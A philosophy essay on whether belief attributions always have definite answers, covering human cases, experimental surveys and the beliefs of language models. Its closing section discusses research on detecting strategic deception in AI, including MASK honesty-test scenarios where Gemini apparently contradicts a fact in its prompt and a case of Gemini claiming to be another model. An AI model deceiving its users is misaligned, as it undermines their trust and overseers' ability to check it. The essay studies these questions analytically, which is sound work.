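Usually a single answer satisfies all these demands. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through thick and thin*, describe a case where none does. Michael, an elected official, has given many speeches about helping the poor and can explain in detail why it matters. Over the years he gives fewer of them. He does nothing to support aid legislation when it comes to a crucial vote, although he has almost nothing to lose by doing so. Does he believe that the legislation is important? Judging by what he says, he does, since we have no reason to think he was lying. But anyone who had relied on that answer to predict his vote would have been wrong.

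We can blame Michael either way. If he believes the legislation is important, he has failed to act on his convictions. If he doesn't, he has abandoned a cause he persuaded others to support. So we have a reason to want to know whether he believes it, but that doesn't guarantee there is an answer.

Marley-Payne argues in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that because speech and action can conflict, only one of them can have an essential connection with belief. If we knew which one, we could settle Michael's case. But both might count towards whether someone has a belief without either being essential, just as comfort and location both count towards whether a flat is good. Everyday practice provides no ranking of the two. A colleague counting votes will go by what Michael does, while a biographer might give more weight to his speeches.

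### Frances and the birthday

In *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, Tumulty (2014) argues that we do better without a definite answer in some cases of this kind. Frances knows how much her close friend Harry cares about having his birthday remembered. If asked during the winter, she would have said correctly that it was on 13 April. But she is overwhelmed with work, and on the day she doesn't call him or send anything. Does she believe that Harry's birthday is on 13 April?

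We can often answer such a question by learning more. If Harry had insulted Frances a few days earlier and she had decided that he didn't deserve a call, her behaviour would fit her belief. Tumulty is interested in cases where no such discovery would help.

Tumulty compares two approaches to them. The first, which she calls the Determinacy View, explains any remaining mismatch as a conflict between states that the person is definitely in. The person may have two contradictory beliefs, or a belief and some other state that interferes with it, such as a fear or one of Gendler's aliefs. Or the person may lack the belief they profess and have the opposite one. On the In-Between View, which Tumulty prefers, some attributions are neither determinately true nor determinately false, and a person may fall short of fully believing something. She still accepts that most attributions have a definite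 truth value and that a hidden conflict is sometimes the right explanation.

She argues that neither a "yes" nor a "no" fits Frances. A "no" might mean that Frances has a false belief, such as that Harry's birthday is in August, but forgetting a date isn't the same as having a false belief about it. Or it might mean that she has no belief about the date, like Harry's new colleague, who has never wondered when his birthday is. But seeing a display of birthday cakes in a bakery might remind Frances of the date, while the colleague would learn nothing from it.

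We might say instead that Frances doesn't believe it yet but is disposed to form the belief, as someone might be disposed to believe that a sentence has more than two words once she considers it. Tumulty replies that people normally come to believe such a fact by getting evidence for it. A cake display isn't evidence about Harry's birthday, so Frances seems to be remembering something rather than forming a new belief.

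Now suppose we say that Frances does believe today is Harry's birthday. On the conflict model, some other state must explain why she did nothing. If that state amounts to thinking that today isn't his birthday, we have again confused forgetting with false belief. If it amounts to thinking that Harry isn't important, her forgetting reflects a low opinion of him, but people sometimes forget things that matter to them just because they are busy. Tumulty thinks we should say only that Frances isn't fully acting as a believer would.

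She thinks the conflict model misunderstands failure. Some failures do consist in succeeding at something else, as when Harry is unfaithful to his partner by having an affair. But someone who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" needn't be singing some other song. Similarly, Juliet's failure to think and act like an egalitarian needn't consist in her being fully in some racist state.

### How a determinist could describe Frances

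The best reply is to accept this point about failure but deny that it has anything to do with determinacy. A newborn baby definitely doesn't believe that Harry's birthday is on 13 April, and we don't need to find something the baby believes instead. The bare claim that there is always a definite answer doesn't imply that every failure to act on a belief comes from a conflicting state.

A determinist can then say that Frances believed all along that Harry's birthday is on 13 April, but didn't believe, on the day, that today was his birthday. She may have written the date on several letters that morning without connecting it with Harry. Tumulty argues that determinists need a conflicting state to explain why Frances forgot and why her inaction doesn't count against her having the belief. But Frances was overwhelmed with work, which explains why she failed to make the connection and makes her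 inaction poor evidence about whether she still knew the date.

The bakery example also supports the determinist's view. If so many things could bring the date back to Frances, it is natural to conclude that she never lost it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, similarly say that a student who can't consciously recall a date in an exam still believes it in the dispositional sense. This means roughly that the information is still in her mind and available for her to endorse.

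This reply seems to me to succeed for Frances as Tumulty describes her, but it works less well if we imagine her losing touch with Harry. Suppose that after ten years she could recall the date only when she saw his photograph, and after twenty the date would only sound familiar when somebody mentioned it. Then pressure of work would no longer explain her failures, and her case would be like the case of Konstantin's half-forgotten surname.

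We can decide whether Harry has reason to be hurt without settling whether Frances still believes it. He can reasonably mind that Frances forgot, but not that his new colleague did nothing, because Frances is his close friend, knew the date in the winter and could have set herself a reminder. Both views of her belief allow for this difference.

### Attributions that change people

Tumulty also argues that attributions do more than describe people. She draws on Victoria McGeer and other philosophers who think that we use them to encourage, criticise and correct one another, and that people often change to fit what others say about them. A friend might say "You really want to quit smoking" to someone searching a bag for cigarettes. Somebody might try to shock Juliet into examining her behaviour by telling her that she believes the races are unequal. Once she has begun to change, telling her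 that she believes in equality may help her to change fully.

An example from the philosopher Gareth Evans shows how much such remarks can differ from ordinary description. A student reads out an essay that says an engine's spark is produced in the carburettor. The teacher asks the class what the student means, and someone answers, "He means the cylinder, sir." This is the right answer even if the student had no thought about cylinders.

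If attributions of belief that aren't true are always false, then we often say false things about one another, even by standards we know well. Tumulty finds this awkward. On the In-Between View, an attribution that is not yet true can be appropriate without being false, and may become true partly because someone made it. Determinists also have to say that someone who changes gradually in this way starts to believe at a specific point.

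The gradual change is a real difficulty for determinists, but the same one that the bank customer's falling confidence raised. The false statements seem less troublesome. When a parent tells a child who has just hit his sister "We don't hit people in this family", nobody thinks the parent is reporting how the family behaves. The classmate's statement about the cylinder may likewise be plainly false as a description of what the student had in mind. So an attribution can be useful, and even the right thing to say, without being indeterminate.

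Tumulty also points out that people want their words, actions and feelings to fit together, and want the same of others, because it makes cooperation easier. This may explain why we press someone like Michael for a definite answer even if he doesn't have one. If he publicly says "Yes, I do think it's important", he will find it harder to ignore the next vote. So our demand for an answer isn't good evidence that he already had one.

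### What "she doesn't believe it" suggests

Some of our reluctance to give a definite answer may come from the way English works. If we say that a woman doesn't believe a shop is shut, people will usually take us to mean that she believes it is open, although the sentence is also strictly true of a woman who has no opinion. Linguists call this neg-raising, because "not" seems to have moved up from the part of the sentence about the shop. It also happens with "think" and "want", but not with "know". Saying that she doesn't know the shop is shut doesn't suggest that she knows it is open.

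This affects how we should test for in-between belief. Someone might be sure that Frances has no belief about Harry's birthday but hesitate to say "She doesn't believe it's on 13 April", because that suggests she thinks it is on some other day. A better question is whether she has any belief about the date. If we still can't answer, that is better evidence of indeterminacy.

Tumulty rightly says that a negative report doesn't always imply the opposite belief. One of her examples comes from change blindness experiments, in which two people swap places during a conversation and the person talking to them doesn't notice. We can say "She doesn't realise there are two people there" without meaning that she believes there is only one. But "realise" is like "know" in this respect, and "She doesn't believe there are two people there" would be more misleading. Tumulty's other example is better, because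 a person who "doesn't really think you're wonderful" may not have thought about you enough to have an opinion.

### Knowing without believing

Philosophers often appeal to what "we" would say about such cases, and several experiments have tested what non-philosophers say. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, offered passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison a candy bar for filling in a questionnaire. Each person read one story and circled "yes" or "no" in answer to one question, which asked either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

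Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but panics in the exam, and writes down the right year thinking she is guessing. Ben drives towards a bridge although he has read that it is closed. In this version of her case, Juliet treats student athletes as less able than others, despite good evidence that they aren't. Jamie has been watching a film in which aliens hatch in taps, and shouts when her friend turns one on. Tim dismisses overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair.

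| Story | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kate and the date | 87% | 37% |
| Ben and the bridge | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet and the athletes | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie and the tap | 83% | 30% |
| Tim and the affair | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The difference wasn't statistically significant for Ben or for Tim alone. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also included stories that they thought had obvious answers. In one, a man watched a tree fall over in his garden, and 90% said he knew it had fallen. In another, a woman was about to be charged a late fee because her payment had got lost in the post, and nobody said she believed she would be charged. So people weren't answering at random, and they seem to have found the five main stories less clear as cases of belief.

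Neg-raising doesn't explain what people said about Kate. Saying that she didn't believe Elizabeth died in 1603 suggests that she thought it was some other year. She didn't think that, so people should have been reluctant to say it, yet nearly two-thirds did. Neg-raising might explain some of the answers about Jamie, who reacted as if something other than water was going to come out of the tap. People who answered "no" may have meant that, for a moment, she believed something else would come out.

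The choice of verb also affects people's answers. When asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "think" to mean something like "guess".

According to Buckwalter and colleagues, Rose and Schaffer asked the same people both questions about Kate, and more than half said that she knew the date but didn't believe it. Rose and Schaffer then asked whether she believed it, explaining that they meant only that the date was still stored in her memory, whether or not she could retrieve it. This time, roughly 60% said that she both knew and believed it. This shows that people can use "believe" for stored information when asked to, but not that they normally do, since Rose and Schaffer had told them what to mean by it.

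### Don and the impostor

*When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) reports five experiments on how people in the United States attribute beliefs. Participants were recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Four of the experiments concern Don, who develops the Capgras delusion after a car accident and says that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine.

In one version of the story, Don carries on eating, living and sleeping with Katherine as before, while in another he refuses to. The experimenters asked 121 people either whether he believed she was an impostor or whether he thought so "at least on some level". In every group, between 90% and 100% said yes, and how Don treated Katherine made no significant difference.

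In the next experiment, 202 people read that Don went on living normally with Katherine, and that he called her an impostor either only once or every day. Each person then rated one statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

| Statement | Don said it once | Don said it every day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Don believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| Don believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
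| Don thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Don thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

Repeating the claim made a large difference, although Don otherwise behaved the same. Rose and colleagues conclude that frequent assertion can matter more to people than consistent conduct. They also conclude that people attribute contradictory attitudes to Don, since those who read the daily version tended to agree both that he thinks Katherine is an impostor and that he thinks she is his wife. This would suit a determinist, who can answer "yes" to both questions.

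Different people had rated the two statements, so Rose and colleagues asked another 55 people to rate both. On the "thinks" wording, the averages were again above zero, at 1.63 for "impostor" and 0.70 for "wife". But averages don't show how many people agreed with both statements. It could be that nobody did, because each person could have strongly agreed with one and been neutral about the other.

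In a further experiment, 137 people had to choose whether Don "actually believes" Katherine is an impostor or "just imagines" it, and 63% chose belief. Their answers were much less one-sided than those to the yes-or-no question. This casts doubt on the claim by Rose and colleagues that people see such delusions as uncontroversial beliefs.

The last experiment tested whether repetition also matters when there is no delusion. A man tells his boss, either once or every day, that the boss is a foreign spy. Some of the 120 participants read that the man had a psychiatric disorder, and others that he had a passion for mystery novels. Daily repetition raised average agreement that he believed his claim from 3.53 to 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 when he had the disorder, but only from 3.37 to 4.27, close to neutral, when he loved mystery novels. So people don't treat every repeated statement as a sign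 of belief. Participants probably suspected that the man who loved mystery novels was joking.

### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter and colleagues think there are two kinds of belief, thin and thick. A thin belief is just information that someone represents and stores as true. A thick belief involves something more, such as emotionally endorsing the information, openly agreeing with it or acting to promote it. On this account, Michael has a thin belief that the aid legislation is important but may not have a thick one.

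Buckwalter and colleagues use the distinction to explain a study by Murray, Sytsma and Livengood, *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013). Karen's parents taught her that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, and she accepts this. In a university physics exam she correctly marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true. 46% of the people who read this story said that Karen knows that the Earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that these readers were denying that she has a thick belief.

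To test this, they changed either the question or the story. In some versions they asked whether the character thinks the claim is true "at least on some level", which should make people consider thin belief. In others they had the character explain or communicate the claim, which should suggest thick belief. They report that both changes led more people to attribute belief. The experiment on Karen's story had 329 participants. The results fit the distinction, but other explanations are possible. Almost anybody can be said to think almost anything "on some level", and a character who explains a claim gives us more evidence that she believes it in either sense.

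Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, draw a related distinction. In their example, Jane believes that a Republican will win the next election because she has studied American politics, while Jack believes it because it expresses his political identity. In three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States, participants distinguished between beliefs like Jane's and Jack's and expected them to affect behaviour differently, even when the believers were equally certain of the same claim.

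If "believes" has more than one meaning, some questions that seem to have no answer may just be ambiguous. A determinist can say that Michael definitely has the thin belief and definitely lacks the thick one. But this wouldn't remove every borderline case. How warmly people endorse a claim and how much they do to promote it vary by degree, and it isn't clear how much of either a thick belief requires. Thin belief depends on stored information, which may fade gradually.

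### What a forced answer can show

Suppose 100 people have to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether Kate believed the date, and 50 say yes. Several different explanations could produce this result. They may all think that neither answer is right and choose at random. Half may be sure that she believed it and half sure that she didn't. They may all think there is a definite answer but that the story gives too little detail to determine it. Or half may take "believe" to mean storing the information, while the other half take it to mean feeling confident of it.

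Forced answers can still show what influences people's judgements. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to versions of a story that differ in only one detail, a large enough difference in their answers is evidence that the detail affects their judgements. That is why the results about Don's daily assertions are informative. Near-unanimous answers are also evidence that people find a case clear, at least given the options offered.

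Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel didn't let people answer "neither" or "sort of". The scale that Rose and colleagues used for some of their questions had a neutral midpoint, but people can choose "neutral" either because they are unsure or because they think there is no answer. An average near the midpoint may also hide disagreement. For example, when the same people rated both statements about Don, the average for "Don believes that Katherine is his wife" was −0.50, but the standard deviation was 1.89 on a scale from −3 to +3, which is large enough that many people must have chosen answers well away from neutral.

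A better experiment would let participants answer "yes", "no", "sort of" or "the story doesn't say", and ask them how confident they were. The experimenters could also tell participants everything the character was disposed to do, then ask whether anything was left to find out. If most participants chose "sort of" and said that nothing was left to find out, they would be treating the case as indeterminate. But epistemicists also expect people to hesitate over borderline cases, so even this result wouldn't show that "believes" has no hidden boundary.

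### How much everyday practice can settle

How much these results matter depends on what philosophers want from an account of belief. Schwitzgebel's stereotype is supposed to reflect what we ordinarily associate with believing something, so if most people see a case differently than he does, that counts against his description of it. If people think that sincerely repeating a claim every day is enough for believing it, some delusions that look mixed to philosophers may be clear cases of belief by everyday standards. The results matter less to psychofunctionalists such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, because they expect psychology to correct the everyday idea of belief.

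The everyday practice of attributing beliefs requires that questions about what someone believes usually have a definite answer. If it were usually indeterminate whether people believed that a shop was open or a bridge was closed, talking about their beliefs would do little to help us predict where they would go. But the practice could still work with a few exceptions, just as we can usefully describe people as tall even though some are borderline cases. So the practice gives us reason to expect an answer in most cases, but not to conclude that there always is one.

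We may also ask yes-or-no questions about belief partly because they are convenient, as *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* suggests. It argues that people understand one another holistically and largely without words, and divide this understanding into separate beliefs so that they can talk about it. If that is right, the sharp line between "she believes it" and "she doesn't" may reflect the needs of conversation more than the person's state of mind.

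When a "yes" or "no" would mislead, we can give a fuller answer. If Harry asks a friend whether Frances knew it was his birthday, the friend can say that she knew when his birthday was but was so busy that it slipped her mind. That answer explains why she didn't call, fits what she would say about herself, and lets Harry judge what he can reasonably blame her for.

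## Whether language models and robots have determinate beliefs

When we ask whether Frances believed that it was Harry's birthday, we assume that she has beliefs and that we know whose beliefs we are asking about. We can't assume either about a language model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each token (usually a word or part of a word) is to come next. To produce an answer, a computer picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way.

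Suppose someone asks whether Claude believes that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It may be unclear whether Claude is the sort of thing that has beliefs. Even if it is, its answers about cobalt may be too erratic for us to say whether it has this belief. It may also be unclear whether "Claude" refers to the trained network, one conversation with it, or the character the network presents in that conversation.

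These possibilities don't all threaten the Determinacy View. If "Claude" could mean either the network or a conversation, "Claude believes p" may have no definite truth value, even though the network definitely doesn't believe p and the conversation definitely does. If Claude is a borderline case of something that can have beliefs, a defender can reply that the view is only about agents and that Claude isn't clearly one. It would be a more serious problem for the view if a system clearly had some beliefs but there was no fact about whether it had another.

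### Whether a system can believe anything

Many theories of belief allow artificial systems to have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store information as ordinary sentences. These agents are an unusually good fit for Fodor's idea that beliefs are sentence-like representations, because their language of thought is English. A dispositionalist who counts only behaviour and inference can also accept that they have beliefs. A psychofunctionalist may not, because their internal workings differ so much from ours. For example, a language agent may have nothing that corresponds to the discomfort people feel when they meet evidence against their beliefs.

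Schwitzgebel's stereotype of a believer includes conscious experiences, so he thinks a robot without conscious experiences could be at best an in-between believer, even if it always behaved as a believer would. If he is right, and such a robot counts as an agent, the Determinacy View has a great many exceptions, because the robot would be in between about everything it seemed to believe.

A determinist can reply that belief either requires consciousness or doesn't, so the robot either definitely lacks all these beliefs or definitely has them. But our use of the word "believes" may not have settled whether belief requires consciousness. In people, the behaviour and the experiences usually go together, so we have rarely had to choose between them, just as people before Newton rarely had to choose between mass and weight. This kind of indeterminacy is different from our ignorance about which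 systems are conscious, a question Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about for a long time. If a robot is conscious, it may fully believe things even though nobody can tell that it does.

Another reason for caution is that a simple chatbot has little contact with the world. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) points out that we can't ask one to check whether a pot is full of water. The paper recommends less caution about using the word "belief" as systems become able to process images, fetch web pages or run programs, and less still as they come to resemble creatures that learn by interacting with objects. If that is right, we could arrange possible systems in a series, from a bare text predictor to a robot that cooks dinner, with only a tiny improvement at each step. Saying where belief began in this series would be as hard as saying where the bank customer's belief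 ended.

### Belief* and quasi-belief

People who work with these systems need to predict what they will do, and can't wait for philosophers to agree about consciousness. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces the term "belief*", pronounced "belief-star", for a state that has the behavioural side of belief without any commitment to experience. A language model believes* p if, roughly:

- it consistently outputs p, or something to the same effect, when someone asks it directly;
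- it frequently does so when p is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely outputs a denial of p or of p's obvious consequences, or claims not to know;
- when p and its other beliefs* clearly imply some q that matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs q or gets into a state that makes it more likely to;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against p.

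This settles what kind of evidence matters, but it doesn't give an answer in every case. Suppose that a model correctly places cobalt in 96 of 100 direct questions, but uses the fact in only 70 of 100 chemistry problems that depend on it, and denies an obvious consequence of it in 12 others. It is unclear whether the model believes* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, because "consistently", "frequently" and "rarely" don't have exact boundaries. Schwitzgebel regards this vagueness as an advantage, and recommends attributing a belief* whenever doing so is accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

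Robots make such attributions hard to avoid. In Schwitzgebel's example, a nurse's assistant robot knows, or seems to know, which drawer a patient's pills are in. Someone secretly moves them, and when the pills are due the robot rolls to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. We would naturally explain this by saying that the robot believed the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, so that "believes" comes to mean what "believes*" means now. The robot would then count as a full believer without having changed. But the model with patchy chemistry would still be a borderline case, because its problem is inconsistent output rather than a lack of experience.

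David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. A system quasi-believes p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so someone who thinks language models have no real beliefs can still accept that they have quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs "are cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. It probably doesn't have the corresponding belief*, since it can't do much with the information besides steer.

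Congdon objects that the term applies too easily to be useful, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have quasi-desires. He thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a system has quasi-beliefs or actual ones. His objection is fair if we want to know what kind of thing the system is. But a programmer who wants to know why a model keeps writing code for Linux would find it useful to learn that the model quasi-believes the user has a Linux computer, and can learn this without deciding anything about the nature of belief.

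On an interpretationist view, belief can be indeterminate because a system's behaviour may fit an interpretation only partly or fit two rival ones equally well. Quasi-belief can be indeterminate for the same reasons. Chalmers accepts that language models are too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs about some subjects, but he thinks they are consistent about enough others to have many. Presumably there are also subjects in between, on which a model is only fairly consistent.

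### Whose belief is it?

According to Congdon, Chalmers considers four things we might be talking to when we use a chatbot. The first is the trained model, but it is just a collection of numbers and does nothing until a computer runs it. The second is a particular piece of hardware, but it handles many people's conversations at once, and a conversation can move between machines. The third is a "virtual instance", which is one model running on several machines over time, but a company can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to replace whoever we were talking to. Chalmers prefers the fourth, the thread, which is a series of steps that each receive the conversation so far from the step before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the thread to a website's shopping cart, which persists while we shop even though no single machine has to hold it throughout.

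Which beliefs we find in a language model depends on what we count as the believer. Suppose a model outputs "Waffles are better than eggs" in one conversation and the opposite in another. If the believer is the trained model, it looks inconsistent, but if each conversation is a separate believer, the two disagree, as two people might. Treating conversations as separate believers doesn't account for reversals within a single conversation, though, and we would still have to explain why thousands of separate believers agree on facts about Paris.

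Congdon objects that a user can reverse many of a model's quasi-beliefs just by telling it to play a villain. The thread continues, but it isn't clear whether the same subject has changed its mind, is pretending, or has been replaced by another. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests thinking of a simple chatbot as playing the role of something with beliefs, and of the underlying model as producing many possible characters "in superposition". Roughly, the conversation so far fits many different characters, and each new word rules some out.

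*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the more literal view that these characters exist and have minds, though the paper takes no position on whether they are conscious. It distinguishes them from fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins, partly because we can ask a chatbot's character about things that haven't come up yet. Nobody can find out what Frodo thought about a subject Tolkien never mentioned, and there may be no fact about what he thought.

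But asking the character may create an answer rather than reveal one. Suppose that, before anyone mentions breakfast, the character is equally likely to turn out to prefer waffles or eggs. The lottery produces "waffles", and the character defends waffles from then on. It seems wrong to say the character believed all along that waffles were better. A determinist can agree, because they can say the character definitely had no belief either way before the lottery. That seems right when the chances are equal. It would be less clear whether the character already had the belief if the chance of "waffles" had been 85%.

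### How steady the answers are

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel tested two models that newer ones have since replaced. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes picked waffles over eggs, sometimes picked eggs and sometimes didn't choose. When asked which element is two to the right of manganese, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began one answer with iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. He decided that neither model had beliefs* about these matters. He found models very stable and good at drawing inferences on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, though he refers readers to Ganapini and colleagues' *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?* (2026) on this.

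A few trials of two old models are weak evidence about current ones. If later models answer more questions consistently, they will have more beliefs*, but there may still be questions on which it is indeterminate whether they have one. A model might always answer correctly about Paris, answer at random about the mayor of a small village in 1911, and usually be right about an obscure river but change its answer when a user insists that it is wrong.

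*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies a similar test of stability to goals as well as beliefs. The test for goals is whether a model's outputs are steady enough that we can best explain them as promoting a goal. According to the paper, the way models play games suggests that they make plans of the right kind, but this evidence isn't decisive.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three methods that researchers use to measure how confident a model is, for example, that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can ask the model how confident it is. They can ask it 100 times who directed the film and, if it answers "David Fincher" 95 times, treat its confidence as about 95%. Or they can ask whether Fincher directed the film and look up the probability that the model gives to the word "True".

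Keeling and Street argue that researchers who report these numbers mean them literally, because the researchers say they want models to be honest about how confident they really are. A model could produce well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person, so the researchers must think there is something to measure besides calibration. But Keeling and Street think it is plausible but not established that language models have credences. Even if models have them, the three methods may not detect them.

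One difficulty is that the answers depend on a setting called temperature. The network gives each possible next token a score, and the computer turns the scores into probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, with scores x and y, the probability of "yes" at temperature T is

e^(x/T) / (e^(x/T) + e^(y/T)).

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of 1, so its odds are 3 to 1. At any other temperature T, its odds are 3^(1/T) to 1.

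| Temperature | Odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 1.7 to 1 | 0.63 |

The network is the same in every row. If belief required a confidence above 0.8, a user could give the model a belief, or take it away, by changing a setting. Users can also limit the model to the most likely tokens. In the extreme case, where the limit is one token, the model will give the same answer every time, even if that answer was only slightly more likely than the others.

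Keeling and Street suggest that we can avoid these distortions by using the temperature at which developers trained the model, usually 1, and allowing any token to be sampled. The resulting number is principled, but we still need a reason to think that it measures the model's confidence about Fincher, since the probabilities are about which word comes next. Similarly, a dispositionalist who attributes beliefs* on the basis of consistent output has to say whether the temperature setting is part of the system that has the beliefs* or part of its circumstances.

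Language models are in one respect better test cases than people. Someone with access to a model can calculate how likely it is to continue any text in a particular way, and can repeat a test without earlier tests affecting the result. So two philosophers could know nearly everything about what a model is disposed to output and still disagree about whether it believes something. Their disagreement would have to be about what belief requires or how the model produces those outputs.

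### Looking inside the network

A representationalist would want to know how a language model produces its outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think we should look inside language models because we can learn less from their behaviour than from people's. To find out which of two things a person thinks more likely, we can offer her a dollar if the one she picks turns out to be true. A language model can't receive the dollar, and we have no reason to think it would want one. But we can inspect every number in the network, change some of them and see how the outputs change.

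They reject the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict text. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, but keeping track of the truth helped them to survive. It might similarly help a network to predict text. If so, the network may have some way of internally marking sentences as true or false, and Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for when such a marking is like a belief:

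- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, it mostly marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: the marks fit together logically and don't change when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: it marks sentences in the same way whether they are about cities, numbers or plants.
- Use: the model relies on the marks, in the way one would rely on beliefs, to work out what to output.

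Researchers can test whether a language model uses its internal marks of truth and falsehood by changing them. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper on a rainy day. If researchers change its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark.

To find the marks, researchers often train a probe, a separate program that uses only the network's internal activity to predict whether the sentence being processed is true. Azaria and Mitchell built probes in 2023 that did this well. In *Still No Lie Detector*, Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences included statements like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negations reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good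 as guessing, even after some retraining.

These probes must have detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein mention other properties that could mislead a probe, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. The result shows that those probes didn't detect beliefs, but the models may still have had beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite later work by Marks and Tegmark, in which models seemed to mark positive and negative statements about cities differently, as weak evidence against uniformity.

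Better probes could settle some questions about what language models believe. If a model's internal representation of a sentence about cobalt met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and always marked the sentence as true, we would have a good reason to attribute the model's occasional wrong answers to the random sampling of its output. But Herrmann and Levinstein say that representations can meet the criteria to different degrees, and that the better they meet them, the more helpful it is to think of them as like beliefs. Suppose a representation is accurate and survives rewording, but works only for geography, and the model uses it to answer questions but not to plan journeys. We could know all this and still not know whether to call it a belief. Uniformity also depends partly on our tools, because its purpose is to make the representations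 useful to us. A determinist who wants a definite answer in every case would need stricter criteria and a reason to think they were right.

### Whether a model has lied

These questions have practical consequences because people want to know when AI systems are lying. On one common definition, to lie is to state something one believes to be false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a deception detector, its designers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that labelling these examples requires claims about what a model believes and wants, and that for current models there may be no definite facts to support such claims.

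One of their examples comes from MASK, a set of honesty tests that Ren and colleagues published in 2025. In some of its scenarios, the prompt supplies the fact that the model is supposed to believe. In one, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the prompt mentions an incident that nobody else knows about. The President then arrives and asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was "100% secure". Under MASK's scoring, this answer would count as dishonest because it contradicts the fact in the prompt.

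Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. Its reply described the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President, as a short story might. When they asked several models how likely such prompts were in real use, all except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked what job the author of a prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that a MASK prompt came from an AI researcher. This evidence isn't conclusive because, as Smith and colleagues admit, a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks. But if Gemini was writing fiction, it wasn't lying to anyone, whatever it believed about the documents.

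In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and it was very difficult to make it say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. After MASK prompts, by contrast, telling a model to stop role-playing and describe itself nearly always made it give its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt about Qwen had probably changed what Gemini believed, in which case it was mistaken rather than dishonest.

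They consider the alternative that Gemini was just following instructions, and reject it because "pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction. This doesn't seem decisive, because an instruction to pretend invites the model to stop pretending when someone asks a serious question, while a flat statement that it is Qwen doesn't. So Gemini might have followed both instructions faithfully without believing in either case that it was Qwen.

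We could also write a series of prompts that gradually change from the flat statement to the request to pretend. If each change made the model slightly easier to talk out of its claim, some prompts in the middle might make it indeterminate whether the model believed it was Qwen. Suppose the model says it is Qwen after one of these prompts. On some acceptable ways of making "believes" precise, it believes that this is false, and on others it doesn't. If the statement meets every other condition for a lie, it is indeterminate whether the model has lied.

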